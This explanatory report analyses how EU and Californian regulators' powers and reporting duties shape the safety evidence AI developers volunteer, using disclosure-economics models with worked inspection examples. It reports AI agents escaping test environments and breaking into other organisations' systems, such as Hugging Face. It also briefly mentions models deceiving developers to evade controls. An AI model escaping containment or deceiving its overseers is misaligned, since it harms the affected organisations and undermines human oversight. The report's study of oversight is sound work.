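# How regulators' powers of access change the safety evidence AI developers volunteer

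## What regulators can demand from AI developers and what developers volunteer

The companies that build advanced AI systems also produce most of the evidence about how safe those systems are. Their staff run the tests, keep the logs and are usually the first to notice when a model does something it should not. Developers share some of this evidence with governments voluntarily and some because a law requires it, and since August 2026 EU officials have had the power to demand more. It is unclear whether such powers lead developers to volunteer more or less. The answer would not settle whether regulators know more overall, because a regulator that receives fewer voluntary disclosures may make up the loss by other means.

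During the summer of 2026 the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) had got out of their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports what Henna Virkkunen, executive vice-president of the European Commission, told four journalists about the incidents in Lisbon that November. She said that developers do send the Commission incident reports, as EU law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some incidents from the press. One reason she gave was that the companies themselves do not always know what their agents are doing. The Commission had just sent both companies further questions about how many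 incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which incidents had happened in Europe.

Her complaint does not seem to apply to the two best-known cases. On 31 July Commission officials said both developers had told them about the incidents before the public heard (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). So within a few months one regulator learned about the same kind of event from private briefings, formal reports and newspapers, and then sent questions to find out the rest.

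### Evidence, powers and duties

Verifiable evidence is information that its holder can withhold but cannot fake. The log of a safety test is an example if the regulator can check it, for instance by rerunning the test. "We tested the model thoroughly and found nothing serious" is only an assertion, because a developer could write it whatever the tests had shown. Whether a statement is verifiable depends partly on the law. A regulator without access to a developer's records must take a summary of them on trust. If the regulator can inspect the records, or if a false summary would bring the developer a large fine, the summary becomes much harder to fake.

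An access power is a regulator's legal power to obtain documents, test a model or inspect a developer without its consent. A reporting duty requires the developer to submit or publish specified information. An official using an access power has to act first and know what to ask for, whereas a reporting duty relies on the developer to notice an incident and recognise it as reportable. Both problems appear in Virkkunen's account. The incident reports submitted under a duty did not give a full picture, and the Commission then had to work out which questions would fill the gaps.

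Volunteered evidence is any item of safety evidence that a developer shares without a rule requiring it to. A developer might be willing to share evidence in a confidential briefing to a regulator that can fine it, but not in a publication that customers, rivals, journalists and people who may sue can read, or the reverse. A law can also require one and leave the other voluntary. Confidentiality also has limits. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the Commission's procedural rules for AI cases, provides that anyone who voluntarily hands over documents for formal proceedings accepts that the company under investigation may get access to them, subject to protections for business secrets.

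Crowding out occurs when an access power or a reporting duty reduces the evidence developers volunteer. When the power or duty increases that evidence, it and volunteered evidence are complements. Total information is everything the regulator learns, whether volunteered or not, and it does not necessarily rise or fall with volunteered evidence. Suppose a developer makes ten safety findings in a year and volunteers six of them to a regulator that has no access power. Parliament then grants the power, and the developer's lawyers cut the number to four because they worry about how inspectors will use what they receive.

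| Situation | Volunteered | Found by inspection | Total information |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access power | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Access power, inspectors find 3 of the 6 withheld findings | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Access power, inspectors find 1 of the 6 withheld findings | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Access power, developer volunteers more, inspectors find 1 of the 2 withheld findings | 8 | 1 | 9 |

The second and third rows both show crowding out, with the developer volunteering two fewer findings, but the regulator ends up with more information in one row and less in the other. If the developer volunteers *v* of its ten findings and inspectors discover a share *q* of the rest, the regulator receives *v* + *q*(10 − *v*) findings in total. With *v* down to four, this total exceeds the original six only if *q* is above one third. The formula treats all findings as equally important, which may overstate the regulator's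 gain. If the two findings that the lawyers held back were the most alarming ones, seven findings could be worth less than six. The formula also holds the number of findings at ten, although a developer that fears inspection may run fewer tests.

### The powers and duties in force in December 2026

Part of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the companies that provide them. The safety duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk". *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI laboratories, puts the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations of training computation, unless the AI Office grants a waiver. California's SB 53 starts at ten times that amount and has a stricter tier for "large" developers with annual revenue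 above $500 million.

In the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, Article 91 covers documents and information, Article 92 covers evaluations, Article 93 covers corrective measures, and Article 101 covers fines. The Californian rows below follow the statute as Kodama and Chen quote it.

| Provision | What the developer must do | Who receives it | Maximum cost of refusal or a false answer |
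|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 91 | Supply its documentation and any further information necessary to assess compliance | The Commission | 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, Article 92 | Give access to the model for an evaluation | The Commission or independent experts whom it appoints | The same, for failing to give access |
| AI Act, Article 93 | Comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | No one: the Article concerns conduct | The same, for failing to comply |
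| SB 53, safety framework | Publish its approach to catastrophic risk and keep to it | The public | $1 million per violation (large developers) |
| SB 53, critical incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, an appropriate public authority | $1 million per violation (large developers) |
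| SB 53, internal use | Send summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, normally every three months | The Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation (large developers) |

Under the EU articles, the AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue" and then request information under Article 91. It may evaluate a model for compliance only if those requests don't produce enough information. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts that advises the office.

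The procedural rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under these rules, the Commission adopts a decision that specifies the technical means of access and the deadline. It can ask for source code, the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that define the model) and the ability to inspect and alter the system's state during a conversation. Its access can match or exceed that of the developer's own employees. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the developer cannot work out from their queries what they were looking for.

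For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the 3% ceiling comes to €600 million. The same ceiling applies whether the company broke a safety obligation, ignored an Article 91 request or gave an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. A fine for ignoring a request or answering it badly is a concealment penalty, meaning a sanction for withholding evidence that is separate from any sanction for the fault the evidence shows. This penalty applies only after the Commission has requested information. A company can't be fined under Article 101 for withholding an item that no request or reporting duty covers.

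These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the obligations. They do not yet fully cover every model, because providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

California relies on reporting duties. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the law's logic as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies powers to verify their claims. Those powers look weaker than the EU's, since none of the provisions that Kodama and Chen set out gives a state official the right to test a model. The law protects employees from retaliation, and staff who work on risk may take evidence of a catastrophic danger to the state's Attorney General or to federal authorities, so part of the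 checking depends on insiders. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.005% of that revenue, compared with 3% in the EU.

SB 53 turns a large developer's promises into obligations, since a developer that breaks its own published framework is liable for the same $1 million penalty. That makes the framework more believable, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague.

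New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, partly addresses this. Kodama and Chen, who wrote before the state finalised the law, describe it as similar to California's, except that it requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Illinois has followed with SB 315, under which independent audits begin in 2028. Unlike a company's own report, an audit lets an outsider examine the company's records.

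### Between voluntary and compelled

The AI Office sent its first requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, in letters titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. A law-firm commentary on Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reports, in Italian, that a Commission spokesman also spoke of "simple requests". In EU law that phrase can have a technical meaning, and whether a recipient may decline to answer depends on whether it has that meaning here.

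The technical meaning appears in Article 75a, which the EU added to the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to the text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, the AI Office can ask for information "by simple request or by decision". When the Office makes a simple request, it must tell the recipient that it need not reply, but that a voluntary reply must be correct and not misleading. When the Office issues a decision, it no longer tells the recipient that replying is optional, and it must warn of fines for incomplete replies too.

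But Article 75a covers only AI systems, meaning finished products, that the AI Office supervises itself. Article 91 covers the underlying models, and neither it nor the Commission's procedural rules for model providers mention simple requests. Under Article 91 the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 makes failure to comply punishable. A provider must therefore answer any Article 91 request, whatever the letter's title, and the Mondaq commentary interprets the law the same way. Every Article 91 request has to state its legal basis, so the recipient can tell which regime applies. The distinction still matters to the large developers, because under Article 75 the AI Office itself supervises systems that a company builds on its own model. A developer with both a model and a chatbot built on it can face binding questions about the model and optional questions about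 the chatbot. For the chatbot, inspectors can also visit the developer's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms.

The legal rules for optional questions are close to what economists call verifiable evidence. The recipient may stay silent, and apparently may leave things out, but may not lie. According to Mondaq, the fine for incorrect or misleading information is up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

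The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is harder to classify. No company has to sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter on safety and security, but Meta has declined. Signatories agree to report serious incidents to the AI Office, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within five for a serious cybersecurity breach. They also agree to have independent outside evaluators test their models, with some exceptions for models no riskier than earlier ones.

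Signing has legal value because adherence to the code is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance by other adequate means. According to the Commission's guidelines, which Kodama and Chen quote, such a company may receive more requests for information and for model access, since the AI Office will understand less about how it complies. The Commission must also take code commitments into account when it sets a fine. On paper, at least, the access power therefore encourages cooperation even when nobody uses it, because a developer can expect fewer demands if it signs up to regular reporting.

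The European Commission calls the AI Office's informal talks with developers, or "technical compliance dialogues", a first tool of choice, and may use its formal powers where the talks are not enough. Anything a developer hands over in these talks is formally voluntary, but the developer knows that a binding request may follow.

For a signatory, it seems best to count whatever the code calls for as reported under a duty, and only what goes beyond it as volunteered. The July briefings on the escaped agents are among the cases this rule leaves in doubt. Both developers had signed the code, but the Commission could not yet fine anybody. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers also think the Act does not cover models still in testing, which would mean the developers volunteered the news. In the same article, a Commission official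 replies that the rules do not apply during tests, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the developers had a duty to report at least the Hugging Face incident.

When a law starts to require disclosures that developers were already making voluntarily, the count of voluntary disclosures falls even if no developer has changed its behaviour. It would be a mistake to report this relabelling as crowding out.

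### What remains voluntary

Much of what outsiders know about advanced models comes from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and known faults. SB 53 sets a minimum for what a developer must publish with a new model, but the longer system cards go well beyond it. The statute covers weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks, serious crimes that an AI system commits by itself, and loss of control. A chapter on how well a model manipulates people is therefore voluntary in California, although the EU code requires signatories to assess that risk. Under SB 53, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls can be a reportable incident, but not if it happens in a test designed to provoke deception. The incident rule therefore lets developers withhold the results of those tests, which are some of the most informative evidence about a model.

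Testing by government institutes before release is voluntary too. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, is responsible for this testing. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that allowed it access to major new models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute also tests advanced models by agreement and has no statutory power to demand them.

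Voluntary arrangements let a developer choose which governments get access to which models. By May 2026, before the EU's powers applied, the UK institute had tested Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, while the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about the model without getting access. OpenAI offered the Commission access to its new cybersecurity model without being asked. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* describes both episodes and concludes that EU regulators depended on companies to volunteer access. Since August, the Commission has been able to use Article 92 if a developer doesn't offer access. CAISI and the UK institute have no equivalent power, so a developer that dislikes their findings can decline to take part next time.

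The deepest reviews are embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators have employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. None of the laws above requires a developer to host one. The EU code expects outside evaluators to have enough time, information and model access, and recommends at least twenty working days before release. But that is access to a model, whereas embedded evaluators can also ask the people who built it what worried them. The nearest compulsory equivalent is an Article 92 decision granting the access that employees have. The Commission does not appear to have made such a decision for either of the developers whose agents escaped. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December 2026 that formal proceedings were in preparation, while a Commission spokesperson said it had so far sent only requests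 for information and was assessing the replies.

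## Why silence can force disclosure, and why it often does not

A developer that dislikes what its tests show can usually keep quiet about them, at least until a regulator asks. Economists have studied this choice since around 1980, mostly for companies selling products or shares. They began with the surprising result that, under certain conditions, a company gains nothing by keeping quiet and ends up disclosing everything voluntarily. Later papers mostly relax one condition at a time to find how much evidence then stays hidden.

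### How silence unravels

Suppose four developers each have verifiable evidence of how safe their model is. The evidence rates one model at 1, one at 2, one at 3 and one at 4, where 4 is safest. The regulator knows there is one model at each level, but not which developer has which. Each developer can either show its evidence or say nothing, and wants the regulator's estimate of its model's safety to be as high as possible.

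If all four developers say nothing, the regulator's best estimate for each is 2.5. The developer at 4 gains by showing its evidence, so it does. The regulator then knows that none of the silent developers has a 4, and it lowers its estimate for them to 2, the average of 1, 2 and 3. The developer at 3 now gains by disclosing too, which lowers the estimate to 1.5, and the developer at 2 discloses for the same reason. Only the developer at 1 is still silent, so the regulator can infer that its evidence is a 1.

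Economists call this chain of inferences unravelling. The standard references are Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In Milgrom's version, a salesman with several pieces of data about a product can report them precisely, vaguely or not at all, but can't misreport them. Milgrom gives a regulated firm facing its regulator as another example of the same game.

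His proof starts with a salesman who can always show the buyer all his data. The salesman will therefore never give a report that makes her think worse of the product than the full data would, so she never underrates a product. A buyer who understands the salesman's motives is also right on average, so she could overrate some products only if she underrated others. She therefore doesn't overrate any either, and she ends up knowing everything relevant in the data.

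If this held for AI, an access power would add nothing, because the developer in the earlier example would volunteer all ten of its safety findings and inspectors would have nothing left to find. The law might still have to make the evidence verifiable, but after that the regulator could wait for developers to disclose it.

### What disclosure costs the developer

In the example, showing the evidence costs nothing. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) added a fixed cost, which accountants usually interpret as the harm done when competitors learn something useful.

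Let safety be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let disclosure cost a developer *c* on the same scale. If every developer below some threshold *t* stays silent, the regulator correctly estimates their average safety at *t*/2. A developer exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between the two choices, so *t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*. With a cost of 0.1, the bottom fifth of developers stay silent. (Above a cost of 0.5, nobody discloses.)

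Here the regulator puts the silent group at 0.1, which is right on average. But it can't tell a developer at 0.01 from one at 0.19, and that may be the distinction that matters most to a safety regulator.

AI developers do face such costs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes them for models that developers use inside their own companies, for instance to write code or do AI research. How a developer divides its computing power could reveal its research strategy to rivals. A description of its safeguards could help attackers, or a misaligned model, evade them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can avoid most of this harm by publishing only summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties. If so, *c* is much lower for a confidential briefing than for a publication,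 and a developer might tell the regulator much that it keeps from everyone else. They concede that even a confidential briefing carries the risk that the regulator will find the developer's practices concerning.

Verrecchia's model links silence to competitive harm, but *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) notes that measures of such harm do not consistently predict which companies disclose. The paper proposes an explanation in which the reader sees what the company knows with random error, whereas in Verrecchia's model the reader sees it exactly.

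That error helps the weakest company among those that disclose. Investors can see that it chose to disclose, but they can't fully distinguish it from the stronger ones, so on average they overrate it. This advantage may outweigh the cost of disclosing. Below a certain cost, every company discloses, however bad its news. This happens under moderate assumptions, such as when the cost and the typical error each equal one standard deviation of the companies' true values.

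Above that cost the model has two possible outcomes. In one, few companies disclose and investors react mildly to silence. In the other, nearly all disclose and investors take silence as a sign of very bad news. In the second outcome, a higher cost brings more disclosure, because companies will pay it only if silence has become more damaging, and silence becomes more damaging when only the very worst companies are silent. The same cost can therefore go with secrecy or openness, depending on what everybody expects. But if a company's value can fall only so low, silence can become only so damaging, and at a high enough cost the worst companies stop disclosing, although the best may still pay to do so. If values also have an upper limit, a high enough cost ends disclosure altogether.

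The model is about share prices, and nobody appears to have tested it on regulators, but a safety regulator reading a technical report it only partly understands seems a reasonable case of noisy processing. An extreme version shows how a count of disclosures can mislead. Suppose the cost stays at 0.1, but the regulator can't understand the reports at all and notices only who sent one. For any threshold *t*, the developers who send a report have an average safety of (1 + *t*)/2 and the silent ones *t*/2, a gap of 0.5. Since the gap exceeds the cost, every developer sends a report. Voluntary disclosure rises from 80% of developers to 100%, but the regulator, which previously knew the exact safety of that 80%, now knows nothing about any of them.

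Bertomeu and colleagues derive a similar result for certificates that companies buy, such as environmental ratings. If companies can secretly choose how noisy the certificate is, about 86% of them buy one that shows only that they bought it.

### When the developer may have nothing to show

The four developers all had evidence, and the regulator knew it. Milgrom points out that this is a strong assumption, because it means his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggests that a model of concealment might let the amount of data vary in a way the buyer cannot check, but he does not pursue the idea.

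*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) and *Disclosure When the Market Is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) consider a reader who doesn't know whether the company has any information. A company with bad news can then stay silent, because the reader can't tell it from a company with no news.

Suppose again that safety is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each developer holds evidence with probability *p*, regardless of how safe its model is. Disclosure is free, and the developer's payoff is the regulator's estimate of its safety. A developer without evidence has to stay silent, while one with evidence discloses it if it shows safety above a threshold *t*.

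The silent developers are then of two kinds. A share 1 − *p* of all developers have no evidence, and their average safety is 1/2. A further share *pt* have evidence and are hiding it, and their average is *t*/2. The regulator's estimate for a silent developer is the weighted average of the two:

[(1 − *p*)/2 + *pt*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*]

A developer with evidence exactly at the threshold gains nothing either way, so this estimate must equal *t*. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

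*pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0

and the positive solution is

*t* = (√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)) / *p*

| Probability that a developer holds evidence (*p*) | Threshold (*t*) | Developers that disclose | Developers that hide evidence | Developers with no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.414 | 29% | 21% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.333 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.240 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

The threshold falls as *p* rises because fewer developers are silent for lack of evidence. At *p* = 0.5 most silent developers have nothing to show, so the regulator estimates their safety at 0.414, not far below the overall average of 0.5. At *p* = 0.9 most silent developers are withholding evidence, so the estimate drops to 0.240, and a developer with evidence of 0.3 now does better by showing it. As *p* approaches 1, the threshold goes to zero and full unravelling returns.

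Full disclosure returns slowly as *p* rises. Even at *p* = 0.99, developers withhold the worst 9% of the evidence. A safety regulator would most want to see that part, so a rise in voluntary disclosure may add mostly good or middling evidence.

The share of developers hiding evidence barely changes between the rows and is highest in the middle one, because as *p* rises, more developers have evidence to hide but each is less inclined to hide it. Silence, however, is a much stronger sign of hidden evidence in the bottom row than in the top one. An official who picked a silent developer at random would find hidden evidence 68% of the time in the bottom row, compared with 29% in the top row. This difference matters once the regulator can inspect.

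Dye's model treats evidence as a single item, but AI developers run many tests. Milgrom considers a closer case, in which the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's data. In the outcome he describes, the salesman reports his most favourable results, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. She can correct for his selection because she knows how many results there are. Suppose instead that a regulator sees one test score of 0.95 and doesn't know how many tests the developer ran. If scores are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single test averages 0.5 and the best of 19 averages 0.95, so the regulator can't tell whether the published score is impressive or ordinary.

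### Whether readers are suspicious enough

In all these models, the regulator draws the right conclusion from silence, given what it knows. Much of the evidence on whether real people do this comes from experiments and consumer markets.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the unravelling argument in the laboratory. One player, the sender, learned a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. The other, the receiver, then guessed the number. Senders earned more the higher the guess, and receivers earned more the closer the guess was to the number. Disclosure was free and every receiver knew that the sender had the number, so neither cost nor doubt about whether the sender had evidence could explain any silence. By the unravelling argument, receivers should have guessed 1 whenever the sender stayed silent.

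In the game, senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was missing. The players also stated what they expected each other to do. How much a sender withheld was strongly related to what that sender expected receivers to guess, and these expectations were accurate on average. Senders therefore withheld because they correctly expected receivers to be lenient.

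Jin and colleagues found this leniency when participants did not receive repeated feedback, so it is unclear how far experience would correct it. The participants were also guessing numbers for modest sums of money, and may not behave like officials whose job is to be suspicious.

Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, studied disclosure outside the laboratory, using nutrition labels and scanner data for salad dressings in New York supermarkets before and after a US law made the labels compulsory in 1994. Before the law, every low-fat dressing in his data carried a label, and most of the fattier ones did not. That fits the first step of unravelling, but the process stopped well before every dressing was labelled. A manufacturer can measure the fat in its dressing cheaply, and shoppers could have worked that out, so neither the cost of measurement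 nor uncertainty about whether manufacturers knew the fat content seems to explain the missing labels. Once labels were compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost a significant share of the market. If shoppers had already taken a missing label as a sign of high fat, they should have learned little from the new ones. The drop suggests that they had underestimated the fat in unlabelled dressings, although the new labels may also have made some shoppers think about fat for the first time.

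The evidence from American health plans is harder to interpret. Jin (2005), in *Competition and Disclosure Incentives*, studied which plans voluntarily released quality data through an independent accreditation body. Many did not, and the incentive to disclose was weaker in highly competitive markets. Gathering the data costs money, so some plans may have stayed silent because of the disclosure cost Verrecchia describes. The effect of competition suggests that plans also considered how disclosure would affect their position against rivals, which the unravelling argument leaves out.

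Suppose the regulator is lenient in the example with safety spread between 0 and 1. Every developer has evidence and disclosure is free, but the regulator judges a silent developer by giving weight *a* to the overall average of 0.5, as if silence meant nothing, and the remaining weight to the correct figure of *t*/2. A developer at the threshold *t* is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent when *t* = *a*/2 + (1 − *a*)*t*/2, which gives *t* = *a*/(1 + *a*). With equal weights, *t* is one third.

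That is the same threshold as in Dye's model with *p* = 0.75, so developers withhold the bottom third of the evidence in both cases. But Dye's regulator is right on average about the developers that stay silent, while the lenient one estimates their average safety at 0.333, twice the true figure of 0.167. An outsider who saw only which results developers publish couldn't tell the two situations apart, even though they need different remedies. The lenient regulator needs to be more suspicious of silence, while Dye's needs to find out which developers have evidence.

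### When a developer only needs to pass

The models also assume that a developer always gains from looking a little safer, but regulators often make yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the regulator in the four-developer example will restrict any AI model whose estimated safety is below 2, and developers care only about avoiding a restriction. If all four stay silent, the regulator estimates 2.5 for each and restricts nobody. The developer at 4 has no reason to show its evidence because it has already passed, so the chain of disclosures never starts, and the regulator clears a model with a safety of 1.

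This changes if the regulator raises the bar to 3. Any developer that stays silent then fails, so those at 3 and 4 disclose to pass. The other two gain nothing by disclosing, since they fail either way. The regulator knows that both are below the bar but may not learn which is at 1.

Uncertainty about the reaction can also keep a company silent. Bertomeu and colleagues describe a model by Suijs (2007) in which a company can't predict how investors will respond to its news and may withhold it to avoid a bad response. An AI developer could reason the same way about a new regulator with no track record. Even if it considers its evidence reassuring, it might worry that officials will see it differently.

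A developer has audiences besides the regulator. A test showing that a model is very good at hacking counts against its safety, but it may impress investors and some customers. A developer probably weighs these audiences differently for different kinds of evidence, so it's hard to say in general which results it would count as bad news.

### Which conditions hold for AI

Whether silence forces disclosure seems to depend on the kind of evidence. For some items, the regulator can be nearly certain that the developer has results. According to Charnock and colleagues, developers already report scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, two tests of research and programming skill, as standard practice when they release advanced models. If a developer left those scores out, readers would notice and ask why. This is close to the case with *p* near 1, so the developer should face real pressure to disclose.

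Silence is harder to interpret when developers use a model only internally. Charnock and colleagues say there is no standard procedure for reporting on such models, and developers do not announce every major internal use, so outsiders may not know that a model exists, let alone which tests its developer ran on it. A regulator can't draw any conclusion from the absence of a report that it had no reason to expect. California requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, which gives the regulator some reason to expect a report, although the law does not specify in detail what the summaries must contain.

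Virkkunen says that companies do not always know what their agents are doing, so a developer that reports no incidents like the escapes of summer 2026 may have had none, failed to notice one, or chosen not to report one. The possibility that it failed to notice gives cover to a developer that did notice, just as the developers without evidence do in Dye's model. Better monitoring inside companies would weaken that excuse only if the regulator knew about it. Developers might also choose to monitor and test less under those conditions.

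It is also unclear whether AI regulators are suspicious enough of silence. The AI Office deals repeatedly with a few large developers, so it should have a better chance than a shopper to learn what silence means. But officials can learn this only if they later find out what a silent developer withheld, and a regulator that relies on volunteered evidence seldom does. The Commission learned of some incidents from the press, but such feedback is haphazard. An access power could provide feedback more regularly, because inspectors could check a silent developer's records for evidence it had not disclosed.

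## How an inspection power changes the decision to volunteer

Before withholding safety evidence, a developer that expects inspectors must also consider what they might find and what the regulator will think if they find nothing. Whether the developer then volunteers more or less evidence depends on what the inspectors can do.

Adding an inspector to the example based on Dye's model, in which some developers have no evidence, shows this. When three quarters of developers have evidence and nobody inspects, half of all developers volunteer it (those with evidence above 1/3), a quarter hide it and a quarter have none.

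The calculations below are new to this report, although the first three cases are special cases of the model in *The effect of exogenous information on voluntary disclosure and market quality* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2020). Total information is the share of developers whose safety the regulator ends up knowing exactly, which is 0.50 without inspection. Developers decide whether to volunteer evidence before they know how an inspection will turn out. Inspectors may find nothing, but they never report anything false.

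### Testing the model or searching the files

Suppose first that the regulator tests the AI model itself. It learns the model's safety with probability *q* = 2/3, whether or not the developer holds evidence. A silent developer at the threshold *t* gets an estimate of *t* if the test works and the general estimate for silent developers, *S*, if it fails. By volunteering it gets *t* for certain, so it is indifferent when

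*t* = *qt* + (1 − *q*)*S*

This reduces to *t* = *S*, the same condition as without inspection. If the test works, the regulator learns the truth whether or not the developer volunteers its evidence, so that possibility doesn't affect the developer's choice. A failed test doesn't change *S*, because the test fails equally often for developers that hide evidence and developers that have none. Volunteering therefore stays at 0.50. The regulator also learns the safety of two-thirds of the half that stay silent, which brings total information to 0.83.

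Now suppose that the inspectors can only search a silent developer's files. They find existing evidence with probability 2/3, and when they find nothing, they can't tell whether there was nothing to find. A share 1 − *p* of all developers have no evidence, and a share *p*(1 − *q*)*t* have evidence that the search missed. The estimate for a silent developer after an empty search is therefore

*S* = [(1 − *p*)/2 + *p*(1 − *q*)*t*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)*t*]

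Setting this equal to *t* and collecting terms gives

*p*(1 − *q*)*t*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0

With *p* = 0.75 and *q* = 2/3 the equation becomes *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, so *t* = √2 − 1 = 0.414. Volunteering falls from 0.50 to 0.44.

Developers volunteer less because the regulator thinks better of them after an empty search. At the old threshold of 1/3, half of the silent developers were hiding something. After inspectors search everyone's files, only a quarter of the developers with an empty search are hiding something. A developer with evidence of 0.4, which used to volunteer, now does better by staying silent. If the inspectors find the evidence, the developer gets 0.4, the same as if it had volunteered, and if they miss the evidence, the developer gets 0.414.

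The regulator still gains. The inspectors find two-thirds of the hidden evidence, which adds 0.21, and total information rises from 0.50 to 0.65.

### Adding a concealment penalty

In the file search, a developer loses nothing by letting the inspectors find its evidence. A concealment penalty *k* changes that. A silent developer at the threshold now gets *t* − *k* if the inspectors succeed and *S* if they fail, so it is indifferent when

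*t* = *q*(*t* − *k*) + (1 − *q*)*S*, or *t* = *S* − *qk*/(1 − *q*)

When *q* = 2/3, the threshold *t* equals *S* − 2*k*, where *S* is the estimate for silent developers and *k* is the penalty. For these numbers, *S* = (1 + *t*²)/(2(1 + *t*)). A penalty of 0.1, on the same scale as safety, gives *t*² + 2.4*t* − 0.6 = 0 and a threshold of 0.228. Volunteering rises to 0.58 and total information to 0.69.

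A small penalty doesn't raise volunteering above its level without inspection, because it first has to offset the benefit of a search that finds nothing. Setting *t* = 1/3 in the same equation gives the break-even penalty. *S* is then 5/12, so 2*k* = 5/12 − 1/3 = 1/12, and *k* is 1/24, or about 0.042. At a penalty of 0.25, the inspectors find nothing because every developer with evidence volunteers it, and developers do so only because the inspectors exist.

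Frenkel and colleagues reach a different conclusion about large penalties. In their extension with litigation costs, a company pays a cost if an outside analyst publishes news that the company had kept quiet, and the cost grows with investors' belief that the company knew the news. No such cost, however large, produces full disclosure, because as more companies disclose, investors come to believe that the silent ones knew nothing, and the cost shrinks towards zero. In the file search the penalty doesn't shrink, because finding a document in the developer's own records proves that the developer had it. A regulator that tests the model itself may find a danger without being able to show that the developer knew about it, which makes a concealment penalty harder to justify.

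The EU's rules seem closer to the file search without a penalty than to the version with one, since a developer may wait for an Article 91 request unless a reporting duty covers the item. The fines make a request more likely to succeed but don't penalize the developer's earlier silence. In the example, that combination reduces volunteering but increases total information.

### Finding out who has evidence

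Suppose instead that the inspectors can tell for certain whether each developer has evidence, but can't read it. A complete list of the tests that a developer has run would let them do this. Developers that are hiding evidence can then no longer pass as developers that have none. Those known to have evidence all volunteer it, as in Milgrom's model, and the threshold falls to zero. Volunteering rises to 0.75, which is also the total, because the inspectors learn no results from their inspections.

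Even an imperfect check can raise volunteering. Suppose the inspectors find a trace of the evidence, such as an invoice for a test, in two-thirds of the cases where it exists. If they find a trace, a silent developer gets an estimate of *t*/2, the average for developers hiding evidence. If they don't, it gets the same *S* as after an empty file search. The condition *t* = (2/3)(*t*/2) + (1/3)*S* becomes 3*t*² + 4*t* − 1 = 0, so the threshold is 0.215 and volunteering is 0.59. Developers volunteer more than they do under a file search, even though these inspectors succeed just as often and learn less when they do. This is because a developer at the threshold gets a fair estimate when inspectors read its evidence, but a poor one when they learn only that it is hiding something.

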